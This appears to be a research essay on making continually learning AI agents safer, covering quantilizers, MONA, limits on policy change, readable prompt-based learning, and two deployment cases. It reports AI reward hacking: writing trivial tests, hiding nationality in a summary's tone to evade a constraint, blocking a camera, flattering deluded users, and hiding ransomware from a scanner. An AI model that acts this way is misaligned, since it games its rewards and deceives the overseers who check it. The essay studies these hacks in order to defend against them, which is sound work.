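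A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, ranks a trusted policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy makes a ruinous payment once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% makes one at most once in 10,000.

The agent is limited to actions that the trusted policy already takes occasionally. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and raising that average requires a smaller q. The guarantee also weakens if developers repeatedly train the agent to imitate its own selected actions. With q = 10%, six rounds could make a bad action a million times as likely. The trusted policy therefore has to stay fixed, which is a problem when the work changes.

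### Short planning horizons with human approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

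They tested this on three tasks, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With the new method, it received less measured reward but wrote better code.

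In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The new method prevented this without anyone having to detect the code.

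The third task was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA led to none. With MONA, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, but its approval signal was perfect. When Heath replaced that signal with a trained model, the best version still showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so more training might raise either the hacking rate or the rate of intended behavior.

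MONA has a serious drawback for learning from real outcomes, because the overseer's approval must not depend on them. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy responded to the tone of the summary. MONA also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user. An agent trained with it would probably miss brilliant moves that no overseer understands in advance.

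For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues generally advise against using it for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. They make an exception when a company can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them. In their example, an agent trained to make a profit starts sending ransomware. If the company penalizes the agent whenever a scanner finds malicious code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

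### A budget for change, or updates that people can read

A company can limit how much the agent changes in a year instead of limiting the reward. *MMLA* (2026) proves a bound on this change for any one situation. If update i moves the policy by at most κᵢ nats from the previous version, the total variation between the original and final policies is at most the sum of √(κᵢ/2). Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, so a value of 0.1 means that no kind of output has become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely.

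The bound is hard to use with frequent releases. If each release moves the policy by 0.0001 nats, the sum reaches 1 after about 141 releases, or 29 days, and the bound then rules nothing out because total variation can't exceed 1. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 over 1,752 releases, each release could move the policy by only about 0.0000000065 nats. Measuring directly from January's version is much less restrictive, since staying within 0.02 nats of that version guarantees the same limit.

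*STABLE* (2026) describes training software that enforces a budget on changes to the weights. It sets the budget from the size of normal updates during a first task, and pulls the weights back harder when the change exceeds it. But it measures change from the end of the previous task, so the total change can keep growing from task to task. A yearly budget needs to measure from a fixed starting point instead.

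*MMLA* also warns that a limit measured on familiar requests doesn't control behavior in new situations, and that a small change can still be harmful. Useful learning uses up the budget too. The budget's main benefit may be that running out forces a decision, because training stops until the company has tested the current version thoroughly enough to make it the new starting point.

People can also review changes if the agent stores what it learns as text. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had a language model read examples of successes and failures, then rewrite the agent's instructions to earn more reward. One task rewarded the agent for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. The new instructions explicitly told it to validate users who followed advice without checking and to correct those who consulted professionals. Deleting such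 passages generally reduced reward hacking and improved true performance.

On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as weight updates did. Leftover phrases in the instructions sometimes still caused some hacking, and the instructions might not mention a hack that the model already used. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) also warns that corrupted feedback can steer instructions toward unsafe behavior with no change to the weights, so somebody has to read the instructions. Text alone may not be enough for the most ambitious uses. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Byrnes argues that an agent couldn't invent whole new fields of knowledge without updating its weights.

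*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests making the most safety-critical updates in text and the rest in the model's weights. It also proposes handing a task back to the original model once the updated one has diverged too far from it. Both are ideas for future research.

### Two decisions

Two example systems are a code-completion tool and an agent that manages a company's spending. The spending agent chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and pays invoices, and its proposed reward is the money it saves each quarter.

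| Question | Code completion | Company spending |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a mistake? | Usually the programmer, before accepting it | Possibly nobody until an audit or a shortage |
| Can people reverse it? | Usually | Often not, once the money has gone |
| When does good evidence arrive? | Within seconds to weeks | After months |
| What can the agent influence? | The code it suggests | Suppliers, staff and perhaps the accounts |

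The code-completion tool can reasonably train with no end date, because a bad version stops wasting programmers' time once the company restores the old one. If a bad version adds a useless suggestion to one request in ten, and each takes a second to dismiss, a service of Tab's size wastes about 2,300 hours of programmers' time in five hours. MONA would add little, because each suggestion is already a single step with its own reward.

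There should still be a limit on how far the tool can change from its last fully tested version, and it should not be able to run commands. The greatest remaining risk is that programmers will accept flawed code without noticing the flaws. Security engineers should examine a random sample of accepted code, and the company should pause training if they find more flaws than before.

The company should limit how far the spending agent optimizes savings. Suppose removing the limit would save an extra $2 million a year, and the worst plausible failure would cost $100 million. An added 2% annual risk of that failure would cancel the gain. The company would need about 150 years without such a failure to be 95% confident that the added risk was below 2%. It also gets results only once a quarter, so it can't correct the reward quickly.

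This agent meets the exception that Farquhar and colleagues allow for MONA. Finance staff could rate each proposed purchase or contract before anyone knows the result, and training would use only those ratings. The agent could store what it learns about suppliers as text that staff can check. Auditors would use the actual savings only to judge whether the arrangement works. The company would probably save less this way, and the agent could still mislead the people rating it.

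It also needs limits that don't depend on training. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes a safety budget that shrinks with the cost of each action. For example, with a risk allowance of $100,000 a month, a $30,000 advance to an untested supplier would leave $70,000 for the rest of the month. The method's guarantees hold only if the system recognizes when conditions have changed and has a safe action available. The payment system should therefore enforce the allowance itself and refer any payment that would exceed it to a person.

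The company could still let the agent learn from the outcomes of decisions where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as buying software subscriptions that the company can cancel each month. It should cap total spending at an amount it can afford to lose.
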